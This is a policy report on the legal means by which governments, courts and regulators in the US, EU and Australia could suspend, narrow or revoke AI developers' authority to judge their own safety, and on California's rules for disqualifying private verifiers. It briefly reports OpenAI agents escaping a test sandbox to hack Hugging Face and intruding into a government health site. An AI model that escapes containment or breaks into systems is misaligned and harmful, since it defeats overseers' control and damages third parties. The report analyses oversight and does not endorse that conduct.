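# Who may revoke or suspend an AI developer's authority to regulate itself, and on what grounds

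## What self-regulatory authority does an AI developer have, and what does withdrawing it mean?

The companies that build the most capable AI models write many of the safety rules for those models themselves. They choose which dangers to test for, run the tests, interpret the results and decide whether to release the model. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the largest American developers, each publish a safety framework that describes how the company tests for and limits severe risks, such as a model helping someone make biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks. Governments have left most of these decisions to the companies.

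In 2026 the question of who could take these judgements away from a developer, and on what grounds, became practical. In July an OpenAI agent, a model acting on its own through software tools, escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. In November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, asked a court to make OpenAI change its practices, according to the Associated Press article *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

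### Self-regulation, co-regulation and delegated authority

Under self-regulation, a firm or an industry writes, applies and enforces its own rules. A tennis club regulates itself when it fines members who book a court and don't turn up. The Penguin Companion to EU describes the practice as voluntary agreement on arrangements "which might otherwise be subject to law", meaning that a legislature could step in but has so far chosen not to.

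Under co-regulation, an industry writes or applies the rules, and a public body approves them and can replace them. For example, letting agents might draft a code on tenants' deposits for a housing ministry to approve, and the ministry could write its own code if theirs failed. The European Union's three lawmaking institutions first agreed on common definitions of self-regulation and co-regulation in 2003, as the European Parliament's *Better law making. Interinstitutional agreement* (2003) records. They also set limits on the use of either method. Their definition of co-regulation, which *Better lawmaking Information Note 2* reproduces, starts from an act of the legislature. Real arrangements usually fit the definitions less neatly, and many mix the two methods.

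Delegated authority is a public power that a public body has formally given to a private one and can take back. In Britain, a private garage can certify that a car is roadworthy because a government agency has authorised it. If the agency withdraws the authorisation, the garage can still inspect cars, but its new certificates have no legal force. Aviation regulators delegate authority to manufacturers' own engineers in much the same way.

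AI developers' frameworks are mostly self-regulation, with some co-regulation. OpenAI, for example, wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to satisfy California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, so it must have some framework. But OpenAI set the risk tiers itself, and it decides whether the risk that remains after safeguards is acceptable. Its legal department oversees amendments. Material amendments go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary, and OpenAI publishes the changes within 30 days. The process does not include approval by a public body.

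### Three holders of authority

The developer holds by far the most authority. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's older and more ambitious rulebook, a model first goes through automated tests. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel whose members the company's leadership appoints for one-year terms, uses the results to judge whether the model has reached a "High" or "Critical" level of dangerous capability. It then judges whether the planned safeguards are good enough and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the final decision and may do so without the panel, but the board can reverse it.

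That procedure includes at least five powers, which are to set the danger threshold, run the tests, judge whether a model has crossed the threshold, accept the remaining risk and release the model, and rewrite the rules. Someone could withdraw one of these powers and leave the others in place.

A developer that regulates itself can rewrite its own rules, whereas a firm under someone else's rules can only lobby for changes. Under its safety rules, OpenAI may lower its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protection, provided that it says so publicly, overall risk does not meaningfully rise and its own safeguards stay stronger than the rival's. In August 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in, the company was rewriting those rules in full, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

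Anthropic divides the powers a little differently. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which the company calls a "voluntary framework", gives the final decision on risk to the chief executive and a staff member called the Responsible Scaling Officer. The board approves changes to the policy. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the AI governance research centre GovAI, notes that the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve a decision to go ahead if the argument for it depends partly on comparing Anthropic's models with the risk that other developers already pose. Anthropic writes in the same policy that the best way to implement its industry-wide recommendations is probably "governance of all relevant frontier AI developers by third parties", who would decide which safety arguments are adequate.

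An industry body is the second possible holder of self-regulatory authority. In finance, such a body is called a self-regulatory organization. Its members fund it, it makes and enforces rules for them, and a public regulator usually oversees it. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body for AI, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) gives the American regulator of brokers as the model. The AI body would lack a public regulator above it, at least at first. According to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, the three companies planned to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027. A body of this kind would have whatever authority its members agreed to give it.

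Private verifiers, who assess developers or their models, have less authority than their name suggests. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that in November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, and promised them "deep access" to its internal models and systems. Under the terms Apollo has described, six people will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask them to remove confidential material, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. They may use what employees tell them only if OpenAI formally attests to it or they can establish it independently. The terms let them inspect and publish, but give them no vote on release. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) welcomed the choice of assessors but judged that the access falls short of the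 employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September. The four verifiers also owe their position to the company they assess, unlike the independent verification organizations that California designates.

### Withdrawal, penalties and product orders

Withdrawal means taking away some or all of a developer's self-regulatory authority. It has four forms, which people often confuse with two other sanctions that leave the authority intact.

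| Act | What the developer loses | How the loss ends | Who judges the next model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspension | The authority, for a time | The developer meets stated conditions and regains it | A substitute, until then |
| Narrowing | One part of the authority: a task, a product or a risk area | No set end | The developer, outside the lost part |
| Revocation | The whole authority | No set date of return | A substitute |
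| Non-renewal | The whole authority, on the day a fixed term runs out | Only a new grant restores it | A substitute |
| Fine for breach | Money | Payment | The developer |
| Order against one product | The freedom to sell or run that product | The developer fixes the fault, or the order lapses | The developer |

Non-renewal is the easiest of the four for the grantor, who may not have to prove any fault when a term runs out. OpenAI could stop working with Apollo this way after four months without accusing it of anything. But a developer's authority over its own models has no fixed term, so it cannot lapse.

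The last column distinguishes withdrawal of authority from other penalties. A company that pays a fine still judges its own models as before, and a company that has to pull one model from the market still judges the next one. But a regulator that blocks three models in a row over the same defect in testing has more or less taken over that judgement, even if it hasn't formally withdrawn the company's authority.

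California's lawsuit seeks both a penalty and something closer to a withdrawal of authority. Bonta bases the case on public nuisance and the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He wants $2,500 for each violation, along with mandated monitoring and secure testing, according to Bonk (2026), *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*. A penalty alone, however large, would leave OpenAI with all five of its powers. If the court also ordered secure testing, OpenAI could no longer decide for itself that a looser test environment was good enough. That would narrow its authority only slightly, since the company would still draw its own danger lines and decide on release. No court has yet ruled on the allegations, and OpenAI's spokesperson objected that the suit appears to single out one company for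 a problem that every major laboratory has identified.

A developer that restrains itself also keeps its authority. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which OpenAI published two days after the suit, describes how the company paused internal training and held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, until it could meet its own safety standards. Both steps may have been wise, but OpenAI took them under its own authority, and the people who ordered the pause can end it.

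### Taking back what nobody gave

Whoever delegates a power can take it back. A British garage, for example, has a delegated power to issue certificates with legal effect. But in most respects, no public body gave AI developers the job of declaring their own models safe. They mostly have what lawyers call a liberty, which is the absence of a duty. A developer may release a model because no law makes it ask anyone first. The White House accord of September 2026, a pledge that six AI companies signed, did not turn this liberty into a delegated power, since it contains no legal duty, penalty or supervising agency, according to Mondaq's *Trump’s AI Accord*. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* supports the accord but faults it for leaving unclear when and on what justification the government may intervene.

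To "revoke" a liberty is to impose a constraint where there was none. The lightest constraint is a duty, such as an obligation to monitor every model during testing, which leaves all other decisions to the developer. A licensing requirement goes further, because the developer may not release a model without permission. The law can also transfer the judgement itself to an outside decision-maker, who reads the test results and makes the finding in the developer's place.

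An agency that delegated a task can usually show that the private body broke the conditions of the grant, and have its own staff resume the work. With AI developers there are often no such conditions, which helps explain why California turned to doctrines as general as public nuisance. There may also be no staff to resume the work, because no public office was judging cyber tests before the companies began to. Withdrawal can't do much good until somebody builds a backstop, meaning the rules or the regulator that take over when self-regulation ends.

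If a developer regulates itself only because no law prevents it, a new legal duty seems to be ordinary regulation rather than a "revocation" of authority. The word "revocation" becomes more apt as statutes come to rely on developers' own findings. If a law imposed extra duties only on models that their developer had found dangerous, that finding would have legal effect, and the developer would be doing a public job even if no one had formally appointed it. The word fits fully once a developer needs a licence to judge its own tests, because a regulator can suspend, narrow, revoke or decline to renew that licence.

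### One right, withdrawn three ways

Self-regulatory authority includes the right to judge one's own cyber-risk tests. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in an upcoming model, Astra. By 1 September it had run more evaluations and concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model met its Critical threshold. With suitable tools and access, Astra can discover previously unknown flaws and turn them into attacks on many well-defended systems without human direction. Under the company's rules, that finding calls for stronger safeguards during development as well as before release. OpenAI set the threshold, ran the tests and judged the results itself, and its finding against itself is some evidence that self-judgement need not be lenient.

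Now imagine a developer with the same rules, and a statute that lets a regulator withdraw this one right.

Suppose a model breaks out of a test and the regulator learns that the developer missed earlier warnings. The regulator suspends the right for six months. The developer keeps running the tests but hands over the raw results, and the regulator's staff judge whether the model has crossed the threshold and whether the safeguards are sufficient. Release now requires approval from the regulator on cyber risk and from the chief executive on everything else, so the chief executive can still refuse a release. Once the developer has repaired its test environment and passed a new inspection, the right returns and the chief executive again decides alone.

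Under a narrowing, the developer still judges models that are plainly below the Critical level, and its chief executive can still release them. For any model near that level, a verifier appointed by the regulator makes the cyber finding, and the chief executive cannot release the model against that finding. If the developer decides which models are near the level, however, it keeps the most important part of the judgement. Anthropic's policy has a similar gap. Unless the Long-Term Benefit Trust requests an external review of a risk report, the company must obtain one only if the report is significantly redacted and covers a model that Anthropic itself has concluded is highly capable.

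When a developer's right to judge cyber risk is revoked, it loses that right for every model, with no set date for getting it back. The regulator then judges the cyber risk of each model, and the developer can't release a model without its approval. The developer would still judge biological risk and loss of control, so someone considering all of its self-regulatory authority could fairly call the same act a narrowing. A revocation order therefore needs to name the authority it revokes.

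A withdrawal of self-regulatory authority also needs to specify the stage of development at which it applies. OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by its own employees, and another before outsiders get access. The July break-in resulted from a test, and one of the two models involved was unreleased. A regulator that controlled only releases would have had no authority over whether that test went ahead.

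## Which public bodies can overrule a developer's own safety rules today?

OpenAI did not need a public body's permission to run the July test that ended in the Hugging Face break-in. Public bodies mostly act afterwards. The European Commission can have a model taken off the market and can replace an industry code with its own rules. California's attorney general can sue a developer for breaking its own rules. The White House has only a signed pledge. Florida has asked a judge to stop OpenAI from developing models without outside approval. Australia has announced a regulator but has not yet drafted the law to create it. None of these bodies has a standing power to declare a developer unfit to regulate itself.

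### The federal government

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page list of commitments. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

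Each company agreed to four layers of control. It monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, especially regarding cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, and an outside auditor or evaluator checks it again. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure the problems get fixed.

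All four layers leave the developer in charge. The company chooses its own auditor, and the National Law Review points out that the accord sets no qualifications for auditors, no testing methods and no duty to publish their reports. The accord also doesn't specify what the board committee must do when an auditor finds a serious problem. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no agency supervises it and it has no clause on withdrawal. A company that dismissed its auditor would break its word but keep all of its authority. The signatories acknowledged that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

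The Cato Institute argues that the accord has more force than it seems to, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection agency, could punish companies that break public promises. The FTC Act bans deceptive business practices, including claims likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. The FTC could bring a case, for example, if a developer announced that an outside auditor had approved its controls when none had reviewed them.

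The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deception. It obtains an order, through a settlement or a hearing, and can seek penalties if the company later breaks that order. In 2012, Facebook settled FTC charges that it had deceived users about their privacy. The FTC later accused it of breaking the settlement, and in 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion and accept a stricter order. The new order required an independent board committee to oversee privacy and an outside assessor, approved by the FTC, to review the company's privacy programme. A similar order against an AI developer would limit its authority to regulate itself. But this process can be slow compared with AI development. Seven years passed between Facebook's two settlements, and AI companies now release several models a year.

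A deception case also holds a company only to what it has said. A developer with a lax safety framework deceives nobody if it describes the framework honestly, and it can reduce its legal risk by promising less. The FTC can act against "unfair" practices whatever a company has promised, but it must then show substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that wider benefits do not outweigh. The FTC can also demand information before it accuses a company of anything. Faegre Drinker's *California’s Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act & More Developments* (2025) reports that in 2025 the agency demanded information from large technology companies about the safety of their chatbot companions.

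The executive branch also has blunter tools, such as export controls. Cato asks whether sanctions under the accord would be only financial or would include de facto market bans through such controls. Anthropic has already faced export controls over its Mythos and Fable models. The June 2026 order against Fable 5 restricted only that product.

### State laws that hold developers to their own rules

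California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. Its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These companies must publish and follow a safety framework, report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and protect whistleblowers, as StateScoop's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs landmark AI bill* (2025) describes. The attorney general can sue a developer for up to $1 million per violation, including failure to follow its own framework.

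SB 53 legally requires a developer to follow its own safety framework, but the developer still writes the framework and may change it. A company that makes a material change has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons. For example, a framework might commit the company to stopping any test in which a model starts looking for a way to escape the test environment. The company would break the law if its engineers let such a test continue, but might not if it had first removed the commitment and explained why.

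A stronger California bill, SB 1047, would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and allowed the attorney general to ask a court to stop them. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024 over fears that it would drive talent and investment elsewhere, according to StateScoop.

The limits of SB 53 may explain why Attorney General Bonta based his suit against OpenAI on older laws. SB 53 provides for penalties, while the Unfair Competition Law lets a judge order a company to stop an unfair practice. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices he objects to, according to the Associated Press. SB 53 also defines reportable incidents narrowly. A developer's loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or bodily injury, and the Hugging Face break-in is not reported to have physically hurt anyone. The definition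 also covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but generally only if there is evidence of increased catastrophic risk.

Bonta alleges that the break-in was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test dangerous models in a flawed environment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). If the case goes to trial, the court will have to consider whether that choice was acceptable. SB 53 largely leaves that choice to the developer.

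New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar. It requires developers to publish frameworks and report safety incidents within 72 hours, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois's SB 315 also relies on penalties but adds audits. An audit could show that a developer had ignored its own framework, which would make a penalty easier to win. But even after a proven violation, the developer would keep the right to write its framework and judge the next test.

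The penalties are also small for these companies. The Los Angeles Times cites an August report that California attracted $366 billion in AI venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic. A $1 million penalty would hurt such companies mainly through publicity. That investment also helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus, which gives California a reason not to press its largest developers too hard, although Bonta did sue one of them.

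State powers may not last in their present form. In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order directing his administration to work with Congress on a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech*. The order doesn't itself repeal any state laws, but an act of Congress could override them.

### Florida's request to a court

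Florida has gone furthest in asking a court to take away a developer's authority to regulate itself. On 28 September 2026 its attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked the circuit court of Highlands County for a temporary injunction, which is a court order to do or stop doing something while a case continues. The motion is part of a suit he filed in June against OpenAI and Sam Altman, after prosecutors had read the ChatGPT logs of the man accused of a shooting at Florida State University. The suit's claims include deceptive trade practices, negligence, defective design and public nuisance.

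WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026) lists all six requests in the motion. Five concern ChatGPT as a product and would require OpenAI to stop offering it to minors in Florida, collecting young children's data without proper notice, misrepresenting its safety, presenting it as having human attributes it lacks, and letting it prolong conversations to keep users engaged. The remaining request would bar OpenAI from developing any AI model without "independent third-party guardrails and approval".

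If the court granted that request, OpenAI could no longer decide alone whether a model was safe enough to build or release. The loss of authority would be a suspension, since it would last only as long as the case.

Uthmeier argues that OpenAI cannot properly regulate its own technology (Walker and Lotz, 2026, *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*), and much of his evidence comes from people at OpenAI. His motion quotes Paul Christiano, a new member of OpenAI's board, who sees "a meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control (Tom's Hardware, *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI*). Altman had told the UN Security Council that OpenAI should not train models without an extremely strong case that people could keep them under control. The motion concludes that the defendants "have asked the government to tie them to the mast"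 (also quoted in Stan, 2026, *Stop calling it safe*).

These statements are good evidence that OpenAI regards the danger as serious, but weaker evidence that it agrees to the injunction. Its spokesperson has asked for policies that cover the whole industry, and a company can reasonably want a law that also binds its rivals while opposing an order that binds only itself.

The request faces other difficulties. The provision Florida relies on allows injunctions "effective throughout the state", and OpenAI is based in San Francisco, so Tom's Hardware doubts that the order would have force beyond Florida. The suit is also about harm that ChatGPT allegedly did to its users, but the request covers models that nobody has used yet. Somebody would also have to choose the third party and set the standard it applies. WLRN's list of the requests specifies neither, and a county judge may be reluctant to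 decide both.

Three days before Florida filed the motion, OpenAI announced that it had paused training of its most capable models. OpenAI could argue that the pause removes any urgency. Florida could answer that it wants an outsider, rather than OpenAI, to decide when training is safe to resume.

OpenAI tried to move the suit to federal court, but a federal judge sent it back to state court for lack of jurisdiction, as Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026) reported on 10 September. In November, Digital Policy Alert's *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer* (2026) still listed the motion in case 26000295GCAXMX as under deliberation. The court does not appear to have ruled on it by early December.

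Alabama's attorney general has also subpoenaed OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in (Alabama Attorney General, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). A subpoena can produce the documents that a later court order depends on, though it can't change a safety rule itself. On 14 October eight more attorneys general each sued OpenAI in their own state courts, alleging that it had marketed ChatGPT as safe while exposing children and other vulnerable users to serious risks (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*, 2026). If several of these courts issued orders, OpenAI might have to comply with all of them, even if their requirements differed.

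### The European Union

The European Commission, the EU's executive, has most of the powers that American authorities lack. Through its AI Office, it enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Developers of the most capable of these models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, those large enough to affect the EU as a whole.

A code of practice from July 2025, drafted by independent experts, explains how developers can meet these duties. A developer that signs the code still writes its own safety framework and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, but it must do both within the code's terms. A developer that doesn't sign must show the Commission that it meets the duties in another adequate way.

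Under Article 56 of the Act, the Commission can replace the code with common rules if the AI Office finds the code inadequate. This is the clearest power in any of these jurisdictions to end an industry's reliance on a code, but using it would take the code away from every developer, careful or careless. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, judged the code adequate in August 2025, and the Commission has not replaced it.

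The Commission would use other articles against a single developer. If a developer concludes that its new model falls below the danger threshold and the AI Office doubts it, the Office can ask for the developer's documents. If these don't settle the matter, Article 92 lets the Office evaluate the model, appoint independent experts to help and demand access, including to the source code. Article 93 lets the Commission require the developer to reduce systemic risk if the evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about it. The same article lets the Commission require the developer to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it.

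Under Article 93 the Commission "requests" these measures, but under Article 101 it can fine a developer that ignores a request up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million, several hundred times California's limit for a single violation of SB 53.

These orders each apply to one product, so the developer still assesses its next model itself. The Commission can probably come closest to a lasting withdrawal of that authority by making a developer's own commitments binding. The developer may offer these commitments while the two sides discuss a systemic risk. For example, if it offered to let an outside laboratory judge its cyber tests, the Commission could make that offer binding, which would narrow the developer's authority.

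The Act generally does not apply to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. After the July break-in, the Commission might therefore have had no basis for acting on the unreleased model in OpenAI's test.

The Commission gained its power to fine these developers on 2 August 2026. On 17 September the AI Board was still discussing enforcement priorities, according to Mondaq. The Commission does not appear to have publicly restricted or recalled any general-purpose model, or fined its developer, under these articles. The law gives the Commission strong powers, but nobody yet knows how quickly it could use them.

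### Australia's proposed regulator

Australia's government announced on 10 November 2026 that it would legislate safety duties for every "frontier AI" company that wants to operate there (Piper Alderman, *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI*, 2026). A new regulator would enforce the duties with "significant penalties", and the Australian AI Safety Institute would provide technical expertise. The announcement came on the same day as the recommendations of a review into an OpenAI agent's intrusion into a government health website.

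The six proposed duties are to

- maintain security controls through development and deployment
- identify and manage serious risks
- allow independent evaluation of models
- notify the government rapidly of incidents
- maintain and publish safety and security frameworks
- respond to updated standards and rules as the technology changes

Most of these would leave the developer to write its own framework, much as SB 53 does. The last duty could matter more, depending on what "respond" means. If it meant that the regulator's standard prevailed over a company's framework, Australia could overrule developers' rules without withdrawing models one by one. If a company only had to explain how it had considered the new standard, the developer would keep the decision. The duty to allow independent evaluation is just as unclear, since the government has not yet said who would choose the evaluator or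 what would follow from a bad result.

The announcement did not include draft legislation, a start date or a definition of the companies covered. It also left out a parliamentary committee's recommendation to limit how the government may use information that companies volunteer about incidents. Such limits would encourage early reporting, but could make it harder for the regulator to act against a developer based on the developer's own report. The government has accepted a separate recommendation to explore protections of this kind.

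### The powers compared

The table gives the position in early December 2026.

| Who can intervene | What the developer still decides | Order or penalty | Can self-governance be withdrawn? | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House, under the accord | Its controls, its auditor and its releases | None in the accord | No | Six companies have signed |
| Federal Trade Commission | What to promise and how to keep the promise | Order first, penalties for breaking it | Partly, through the terms of an order | No known case over the accord |
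| California's attorney general, under SB 53 | The content of its framework and its test results | Up to $1 million per violation | No | The reported claims against OpenAI rest on other laws |
| New York and Illinois, under RAISE and SB 315 | Much the same, with audits in Illinois | Penalties | No | New York's law starts on 1 January 2027 |
| California court, in the suit against OpenAI | Whatever an order leaves open | Changed practices, penalties, surrender of profits | Partly, if the order is specific enough | No ruling |
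| Florida court | Development only with outside approval, if the motion succeeds | Temporary injunction | Yes, while the case lasts, but perhaps only within Florida | No known ruling |
| European Commission | Its framework and first assessment of each model | Evaluation, restriction, withdrawal or recall of a model; fines up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | For the industry, by replacing the code; for one developer, only model by model or through binding commitments | No known restriction, recall or fine |
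| Australia's proposed regulator | Its framework, subject to updated standards | "Significant penalties", amount not set | Not specified | No draft law when announced |

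## How can California suspend or terminate a private AI verifier?

Two laws that California's governor signed on 9 September 2026 will let the state disqualify private companies that assess AI developers. The state will be able to revoke the designation that SB 813 creates for expert verifiers and remove AI auditors from the register that AB 1405 creates.

### Regulatory markets

SB 813 grew out of an idea that Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, first published in 2019. As they explain in *Regulatory Markets* (2026), governments lack the technical knowledge to write detailed rules for AI and can't keep up with its development. Companies have that knowledge, but voters can't hold them accountable for how they trade public safety against faster innovation.

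Under Hadfield and Clark's proposal, the government sets the results it wants, such as a reasonably low accident rate for self-driving cars. Private regulators work out how to achieve them and apply to the government for licences. Every company in the industry must buy the services of a licensed regulator, but it can choose which one. Competing for customers gives the regulators a reason to invent better and cheaper tests. The government audits the regulators against the results it set.

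This arrangement only works if the government can revoke a regulator's licence, because some companies will look for the most lenient regulator, and one that approved everything would attract plenty of customers. Hadfield and Clark therefore want a "formal, publicized procedure for regulating the regulator" (quoted in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What are regulatory markets?*, 2020).

*Liability for misuse of models* summarises a related proposal by the policy analyst Dean Ball, under which a private regulator could withdraw a developer's legal protection if the developer broke its standards. The government could in turn revoke the regulator's licence for negligence, such as ignoring a developer's violations. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* traces this approach from Hadfield through Ball to Fathom, the nonprofit that sponsored SB 813.

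### The March 2025 bill

State Senator Jerry McNerney's bill originally called the private regulators "multistakeholder regulatory organizations". Under the March 2025 version, an applicant would submit a plan to California's attorney general for auditing developers and limiting risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The attorney general could designate the applicant for three years but could not modify its plan. The organization would then certify AI models and applications, and decertify any that no longer met its requirements.

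Certification was voluntary, according to the Office of Sen. McNerney, but it would give developers legal protection. If a certified model injured someone or damaged property, the developer could defeat a resulting claim by showing that the model was certified at the time, unless the developer had caused the harm intentionally.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis for an April 2025 hearing, *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), criticized the bill. The attorney general could revoke a designation on five grounds, but the only specified ways to find out whether any of them applied were to read the organization's annual report and its audit of itself. Revocation was also the only sanction, so an attorney general who discovered a moderately serious failure would have had to either overlook it or end the organization's certification work.

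The committee also expected competition to favor lenient verifiers. Verifiers would sell certificates to developers, and a developer that wanted protection from lawsuits had good reason to buy the one that was easiest to get. Hadfield and Clark expect competition to improve regulation, but that depends on a government that can tell good regulators from bad ones. Several groups doubted that the attorney general had the money or technical expertise to do this.

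The committee imagined a company that notices serious faults in certified self-driving software but puts its cars on the road anyway, and one of the cars kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family could not hold the company or the software's developer liable. The attorney general could revoke the certifier's designation, but this would not help the family.

Three advocacy groups argued that the wording of the grounds made revocation too difficult. An organization could mislead the attorney general as long as it didn't do so "materially", and could depart from its plan as long as it didn't do so systematically. The bill also appeared to oblige the attorney general to designate at least one organization, even if no applicant was good enough. Fathom told the committee that it was one of probably only a handful of organizations with the necessary expertise. An attorney general might therefore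 hesitate to revoke a designation for lack of a replacement.

McNerney agreed to weaken the legal protection. Certification would create only a presumption that the developer had taken due care, and an injured person could overcome it with contrary evidence.

### The two lists of grounds

The power to revoke then changed hands twice. The version the Senate passed in January 2026 gave it to a new state commission, which could withdraw a verifier's approval "at any time", according to the Office of Sen. McNerney. By June, the commission was to write procedures for suspending auditors, based on five listed matters, and publish two levels of safety standards, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). Amendments on 24 August removed both the commission and the duty to write these standards, according to *SB 813 (McNerney) California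 Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission* (2026), a letter of opposition from the Business Software Alliance, a software trade group.

The final law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the job to the Government Operations Agency, which includes the state's Department of Technology. By 1 January 2028, the agency must write criteria for designating independent verification organizations and procedures for suspending or terminating a designation. The procedures must take account of six matters, which the table lists beside the five grounds from March 2025.

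| March 2025: the attorney general could revoke if | September 2026: the agency's procedures must consider |
|---|---|
| The organization's plan was materially misleading or inaccurate | Material misrepresentations in its application, audit reports or required disclosures |
| It systematically failed to follow its plan | Failures to adhere to appropriate standards |
| A material change compromised its independence from the AI industry | Conflicts of interest that impair its independence |
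| New technology had made its methods obsolete | No equivalent |
| A model or application it had certified caused significant harm | No equivalent |
| No equivalent | Failure to maintain adequate documentation |
| No equivalent | Conduct that reasonably calls its integrity, objectivity or competence into question |
| No equivalent | Lapses in cybersecurity |

Any one ground on the 2025 bill's list was enough for the attorney general to revoke a designation, whereas the agency only has to consider the 2026 list when it writes its procedures. The agency still has to decide how serious a lapse must be and whether the verifier gets a hearing, so nobody yet knows whether a single false audit report would end a designation.

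The 2026 law extends the ground of misrepresentation to a verifier's everyday work, so falsely claiming in an audit report to have run a test is a ground in itself. The 2025 bill would have treated that claim mainly as a departure from the verifier's plan, which counted only if it was systematic.

The second change stops the verifier from setting the standards it is judged by. Under the 2025 bill, a verifier could reduce its risk of revocation by promising little in its plan, just as a developer can with its safety framework. "Appropriate standards" come from outside the verifier, but the phrase is vague, and the August amendments removed the state standards that might have made it specific. The agency must now convene working groups, which include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, to help identify standards.

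The new wording on independence covers conflicts that existed from the start, whereas the 2025 ground applied only if a verifier's independence had worsened. Verifiers may still charge the companies they assess reasonable market rates, as long as payment doesn't depend on the result. A verifier could earn most of its income from one developer without breaking that rule, and the agency would have to judge whether the relationship had impaired the verifier's independence. AI Frontiers proposes compulsory liability insurance instead, because an insurer that underestimates a risk loses its own money.

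The three additions make it easier to act against a careless verifier. The agency can rely on missing records without proving that the audit reached the wrong conclusion. Cybersecurity matters because a verifier may hold a developer's secrets or have access to unreleased models, which a thief could steal even if the verifier's audits were excellent. The third addition, which covers integrity, objectivity and competence, is broad enough to include misconduct that isn't specifically listed.

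The two grounds dropped from the final law would have let the state remove a verifier that had done nothing wrong. Suppose a verifier measures cyber risk with a set of hacking puzzles, and every new model can solve all of them, so the puzzles no longer distinguish dangerous models from very dangerous ones. Under the 2025 version, the attorney general could have revoked the verifier's designation for obsolete methods. Under the final law, the agency might argue that a verifier that keeps using such puzzles is incompetent, or the agency could update its designation criteria, which it must review regularly. Both routes seem slower and easier to contest.

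Similarly, if a certified model had caused significant harm, the attorney general would not have needed to show that the certifier had made a mistake. The agency, however, will probably have to find some fault in the verifier's work. This protects verifiers from losing their designation through bad luck, but it also requires the agency to understand the audit well enough to criticise it.

### Sanctions and monitoring

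The final law lets the agency suspend a verifier, which partly addresses the complaint that revocation was the only sanction. But it does not provide for fines, or for narrowing a designation when, for example, a verifier assesses biological risk well but cyber risk poorly. It also drops the three-year term, so unless the agency sets a term in its rules, the state cannot let a designation expire and must have grounds to end it.

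The committee's complaint about monitoring still largely applies. Each verifier must send the agency and the legislature an annual report that summarises its methods and describes changes in its governance or funding. The first report is due no sooner than 12 months after designation. A verifier may redact the report to protect trade secrets or public safety, but must keep the full version for five years. SB 813 does not expressly let the agency read the redacted material or inspect the verifier.

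The entry requirements may also make it harder to terminate a verifier's designation. The Business Software Alliance, whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, objects that applicants need no minimum experience, recognised accreditation or independently validated methods. If the agency designates a verifier without requiring any of these, it can't easily use their absence as grounds for termination later.

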